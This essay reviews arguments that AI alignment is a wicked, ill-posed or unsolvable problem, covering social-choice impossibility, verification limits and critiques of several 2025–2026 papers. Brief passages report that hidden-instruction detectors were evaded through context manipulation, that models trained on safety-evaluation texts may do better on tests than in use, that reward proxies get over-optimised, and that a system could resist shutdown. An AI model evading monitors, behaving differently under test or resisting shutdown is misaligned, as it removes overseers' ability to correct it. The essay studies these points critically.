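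- A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. A planner who blames poverty on low wages has a different problem from one who blames poor schools, and each diagnosis already implies a remedy.
- It has no stopping rule. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
- Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and people judge them by different values.
- No test settles whether a solution worked, because its consequences continue for years.

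Critics say the label "wicked problem" covers too much. The political scientist B. Guy Peters argued in 2017 that few policy problems have all ten properties of a wicked problem. Two years later, Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe rejected the division into wicked and tame problems, arguing that problems differ by degree. Calling a whole problem wicked can also hide the parts that people know how to solve. Aligning a chatbot includes fairly tame problems, such as stopping it from printing credit card numbers, as well as less tame ones, such as deciding when it should override a user's wishes.

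Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a similar case about alignment in three steps. First, human values do not provide a unique, fixed target. Second, if somebody fixes a target anyway, nobody can guarantee that an AI system will meet it in open-ended use. Third, even if every system met the target, the systems could still produce a harmful society together.

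### Three people and one assistant

Values differ between people and change over time, and AI may change them too. If people who talk to AI systems every day become more willing to let the systems make decisions, the systems might appear better aligned in a later survey even though only the people have changed. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*.

He also warns against judging alignment by results. If an AI system in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, its developers would probably have been delighted. If Transformers later caused great harm, someone could call that system misaligned in hindsight, even though it had done what everyone wanted.

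Even people whose values never change may not give an AI a single target to align with. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo must decide how a shared assistant should respond when someone asks for a risky diet. The assistant can answer, answer with a warning, or refuse. Cleo likes the warning least because she thinks it makes bad advice look responsible.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
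| Ana | Answer | Warn | Refuse |
| Ben | Warn | Refuse | Answer |
| Cleo | Refuse | Answer | Warn |

Ana and Cleo prefer answering to warning, Ana and Ben prefer warning to refusing, and Ben and Cleo prefer refusing to answering. Each policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority has no consistent ranking even though each person does.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other way of combining rankings avoids every such difficulty. Suppose there are at least two people and three options, and a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Arrow's theorem is that no rule can also meet these three conditions:

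- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group prefers X to Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides.

Demanding such a rule is a formulation failure in the strict sense. But Arrow's conditions let the rule use only people's rankings. A rule that also considered how strongly people feel could favour Ana if she cares a great deal about the question and Cleo barely cares, provided someone can compare the strength of their feelings. People can also accept a tie and draw lots.

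In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley applied impossibility results of this kind to AI. He drew on theorems showing that a single person's judgements about which populations are better can conflict. The best-known example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, starts with a million very happy people. Making them all slightly happier and adding a million people whose lives are barely worth living seems to be no loss. Sharing the happiness equally and raising the total then seems to be an improvement. Many such steps lead to an enormous population whose lives are all barely worth living, which most people think is worse than the original million.

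Eckersley concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not have one exact objective that ranks every outcome. He proposed objectives that leave some comparisons uncertain. Such a system could refer those cases to people, who would then have to settle them.

### Fair procedures and conflicting aims

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) accept that people's values differ. According to Großmann, they propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process rather than with one fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one value system is correct, but objects that somebody must now define a fair process.

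The vote about the diet shows why that can be difficult, because whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the three people first choose between answering and warning, answering wins and then loses to refusing. If they first choose between warning and refusing, warning wins and then loses to answering.

Still, agreeing on a procedure may be easier than agreeing on values. People often accept a court's judgment or an election result they dislike, though they would not accept the same decision from an opponent. They can also repeat a procedure when their values change. Under the proposal, people would still have to agree on a procedure, but they probably have more experience solving that problem.

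Dai and Xiao (2025) argue that developers can manage conflicting aims together without resolving the conflict. Fairness in predicting crime is a well-known example. Suppose a court uses a program that labels defendants "high risk" or "low risk". In both of two groups, 60% of those with the high label and 20% of those with the low label later reoffend, so the labels mean the same thing for everyone. But the groups have different overall rates of reoffending (all the figures are invented):

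| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffend | 40% | 30% |
| Share labelled high risk | 50% | 25% |
| Share of those who don't reoffend but are labelled high risk | 33% | 14% |

People in group A who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get the high label as those in group B. Making these error rates equal would generally make the labels mean different things in the two groups. A court can't have both kinds of fairness here, but it can limit how far it departs from each, or use the program only to decide who gets extra support. Großmann agrees that useful systems can have conflicting aims, but points out that somebody must keep choosing between them.

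### A fixed target without a guarantee

Some targets are precise, such as a list of actions an agent may take. Großmann accepts that developers can sometimes meet a narrow target under restricted conditions. He doubts they can guarantee success in open-ended use, and explains his doubts about each of the usual methods.

Developers could try to verify the system before they release it. But verifying programs in general is undecidable, which means no algorithm can do it correctly for every program. Researchers have also proved that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every such network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

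Monitoring a system in use has other weaknesses. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) found that detectors of hidden instructions did little better than chance when attackers manipulated the context. After Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts describing safety evaluations, the models refused more harmful requests in safety tests. Good test results may therefore partly reflect a model's familiarity with testing.

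Training relies on a measurable substitute for what people want, such as a score that predicts human ratings. In experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), training harder to raise such a score at first improved the results, as judged by a better measure, and then made them worse.

Rare failures also add up. A hypothetical model that fails once in a million conversations and holds a billion a day would fail a thousand times a day. Großmann uses this argument against people who consider approximate alignment good enough. He adds that failures may spread if AI systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems that cut corners.

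This is good evidence against a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a well-aligned system cannot exist. An airliner may meet its safety target even though nobody can prove it before the first flight. The thousand failures matter more if each helps someone build a weapon than if each is a rude answer. The approximate standard can be good enough for some uses and far too low for others, as Großmann himself accepts.

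### Good systems in a harmful society

Suppose a planning office can read 50 objections a month, and AI assistants help 5,000 residents write one honest objection each. Every assistant has done what its user wanted, but the office can no longer do its job. Großmann points out that many institutions rely on the time and effort it takes to write to them.

Accurate information can also lead to a bad result. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and a program sends a patrol each day to the one with more recorded crimes. District A starts with 11 recorded crimes and district B with 10. The patrol goes to A, finds a crime and records it, so the program sends it there again the next day. Every record is true, but the patrol never visits B. Ensign and colleagues (2018) found runaway effects like this in predictive policing.

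Shen and colleagues (2026) compared individual AI agents with organisations of several agents, all built from models trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The organisations were better at achieving business goals, but their solutions followed the principles less well. Großmann admits that this and similar studies do not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies support only the weaker claim that training each agent well may not be enough.

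If the residents' assistants count as misaligned because human values include having a planning office that works, then each assistant's alignment depends on what thousands of other assistants are doing. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the behaviour of one assistant is the specification, a well-functioning society is the requirement, and the behaviour of everyone else belongs to the domain assumptions. A developer can meet the specification and still miss the requirement if those assumptions are false.

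### Does alignment contradict itself?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes much further and claims that making AI safe through machine learning involves a logical contradiction. He calls it the *enumeration paradox*:

1. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for complex behaviour.
2. A safe system must follow those rules.
3. A system learns a rule from a comprehensive set of examples.
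4. Nobody can produce a comprehensive set without already knowing the whole rule.

The argument fails at the third step, because machine learning is useful precisely when the examples are not comprehensive. Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a handwritten 7, but a program trained on a few thousand examples labelled by people recognises new ones well. If the argument were valid, it would rule out such a program too.

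Yao could fairly reply that safety leaves no room for the occasional misread digit. That supports the conclusion that a finite set of examples can't guarantee perfect behaviour in every new case, but it doesn't make the demand for safety contradictory. No system could meet a contradictory demand, yet a program that always gives the same harmless reply would break no rule against harmful replies. That program would be useless, but Yao would need a further argument to show that every useful system must fail.

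He also presents five mathematical arguments that he considers independent. One is that safe policies have *measure zero* among all the policies a network could have, where a policy is a way of responding to inputs. A set of measure zero takes up no volume, just as a line takes up no area on a dartboard. A dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on the line.

Yao requires networks to be safe by a minimum margin, and argues that a tiny change to a safe network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can always reduce its margin below that minimum. But he also states in his proof that the margin changes continuously with the parameters. If a network has more than the required margin, all sufficiently small changes leave it safe, so the safe networks around it do take up volume.

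A model with a single parameter, *w*, shows the mistake. It turns an input *x* into the output *wx*, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and any output above 1 is harmful. Harmful outputs begin where *x* = 1/*w*. If safety requires that point to be at least 0.25 beyond the largest input, then

$$\frac{1}{w} \geq 1.25, \quad \text{so} \quad w \leq 0.8$$

Someone who picked *w* at random between 0 and 1 would get a safe model 80% of the time.

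Yao also tested 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. He takes this as support for the theorem. The test shows that safe policies were rare in his sample, by a looser standard than the theorem's, but if those policies came from a set of measure zero, random sampling would almost certainly have found none of them.

Even if safe policies had measure zero, training could still reach them, because it does not pick policies at random. For example, a model with two parameters might be safe only if they are equal. The safe pairs then form a line in a plane, which has measure zero. If the parameters start at 5 and 1 and each training step halves the difference, they become 4 and 2, then 3.5 and 2.5, and get arbitrarily close to 3 and 3. A designer could also use the same number for both parameters from the start.

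To support the claim that training will never reach the safe set, Yao uses a theorem about *generic* paths, meaning typical paths that nobody has aimed at the set. He also has to assume that the safe set is thinner than measure zero implies. In the plane, for example, the line of points with equal coordinates has measure zero but is too thick for his theorem, which needs something like isolated points.

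Another of Yao's results is more solid. He proves that checking whether a given policy is ever unsafe is, in the worst case, about as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true for every combination of its variables. No known method is always much faster than trying every combination. Yao argues that worst cases matter for advanced AI because a capable system may search for them. But developers can choose to build systems that are easier to check, which he lists as one of three ways forward. He describes his results as "not a declaration of impossibility".

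### What agreement costs

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) asks how much communication alignment takes when everyone is rational and wants to cooperate. The people and AI systems start with different beliefs about several tasks, each of which has one objective, such as how well some outcome serves a patient. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of every objective are close.

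He proves that this always succeeds, and that the number of messages needed is at most proportional to

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

where *M* is the number of objectives, *N* the number of people and AI systems, *D* the number of possible situations in the largest task, *ε* the permitted disagreement and *δ* the permitted chance of failure. Doubling the number of objectives multiplies the first term by 2 and the second by 8. Doubling the number of participants multiplies them by 4 and 128.

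*D* can be the worst obstacle, because a task that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible situations, and each further fact doubles that number. The formula is an upper limit, so a better method might need fewer messages, but Nayebi also proves a lower limit and concludes that no method can avoid the slowdown when the number of tasks or participants grows exponentially. Participants do much worse when their computing power is limited and their messages are unclear.

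This result is more useful than a claim of contradiction because it suggests what to change. Developers can give a system fewer objectives or a narrower task, or find a structure in the task that makes most situations irrelevant. However, the model takes the objectives as given. Ana, Ben and Cleo could agree on exactly what each policy would do and still disagree about which to choose.

### Three ways to restate the task

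*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) borrows a model from economics in which a *principal* gives a task to an *agent*. For example, a landlord (the principal) may hire a manager (the agent) who cares more about his fee than about the building, or who knows that the roof leaks when the landlord doesn't. LaCroix identifies three sources of trouble with AI: a badly specified objective, information that people lack about the system, and conflict between the people it affects. He therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this.

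*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against talk of "solving" alignment because alignment is a class of problems that arise to different degrees. It compares alignment to raising children or running an economy, which people manage but never finish. A commenter replied that an automated system good at managing and negotiating would itself be a solution. That is a reasonable use of the word "solution", but people would still have to decide whose interests the system should serve.

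LaCroix mostly moves the problem from engineers to institutions. This is an improvement where engineers had been making political choices without noticing. It changes little for a narrow system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because the people involved largely agree on what a good prediction is.

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) proposes asking people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer they prefer. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences may learn to flatter. Cheng argues that errors, unlike preferences, can be checked one by one, and that prohibitions can accumulate until almost any answer they still permit is acceptable. He presents no new experiments, but cites an earlier one in which penalising wrong answers to maths problems worked about as well as standard methods that also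 reward right ones.

Maths is an unusually favourable case because a wrong answer is wrong whoever asks. In medicine, it is wrong to give a stranger a patient's records, but a surgeon may need them. Prohibitions can also conflict, as the two rules at the level crossing did, although Cheng assumes they do not. A model can obey many prohibitions by saying nothing, and Cheng accepts that helpfulness may need positive preferences. His proposal may solve the part of alignment that involves clear errors, but it does not resolve disputes about values.

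*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the problem as the gap between the true objective and the *proxy*, the measurable substitute used for learning. It proposes replacing the single proxy with a large collection of requirements, each with its own test data and pass mark. A self-driving car might have one requirement for stop signs and another for rare hazards, so that smoother driving on empty roads could not make up for hitting a pedestrian. Developers would train the car on some requirements and test it on others that were not used in training.

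They calculate how much testing is needed to detect a model that misses more than 1% of the requirements by more than 0.1, when losses run from 0 to 1. Testing 600 randomly chosen requirements with 35 examples each is enough, because a model that bad would pass every test at most 5% of the time.

This solves one part of the problem, because it replaces a vague hope that good behaviour will carry over with a number that anyone can check. But the 1% applies only to the developers' own collection. The tests don't cover a requirement that nobody thought to include, and the model can pass despite a terrible failure if the collection gives that failure little weight. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that all their guarantees depend on the choice of collection, and that how to choose it remains an open question. Ana, Ben and Cleo would now have to argue about what goes into the collection.

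### Law and medicine

A field can do good without a fixed and agreed goal. Doctors disagree about what health is and when to stop treating a dying patient, but they and other health workers eradicated smallpox. Courts settle many disputes that people might otherwise settle by force, even though lawyers disagree about whether prisons should punish, deter or reform.

Both fields make progress where people largely agree. Almost nobody wants smallpox, whatever else they think about health. Almost everybody would rank human extinction last, so a vote on whether an AI system should avoid causing it need not produce a cycle. MIRI wants AI development to stop until the alignment problem has been solved, and Großmann objects that this treats alignment as something to solve once and for all. MIRI's main concern is extinction, though, and people disagree much less about avoiding that than about "human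 values", which weakens his objection. Großmann answers that nobody can identify every path to catastrophe in advance. He may be right, but that is a problem of prediction and proof rather than of conflicting values.

The comparison with law and medicine is a strong objection to the claim that alignment work is pointless, but a weaker one to Großmann's practical advice, which resembles what those fields already do. He says alignment research is valuable, and wants continuous monitoring, clear responsibility for what AI agents do, and institutions that can adapt quickly when something goes wrong.

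People in law and medicine also had time to learn from their mistakes. Doctors gave up bloodletting after centuries of harming patients with it, and an appeal court can free someone whom a lower court wrongly convicted. AI developers can learn the same way as long as failures are small enough to survive and people can still correct the systems. They could not do so if a system resisted shutdown or if the first failure killed millions of people.
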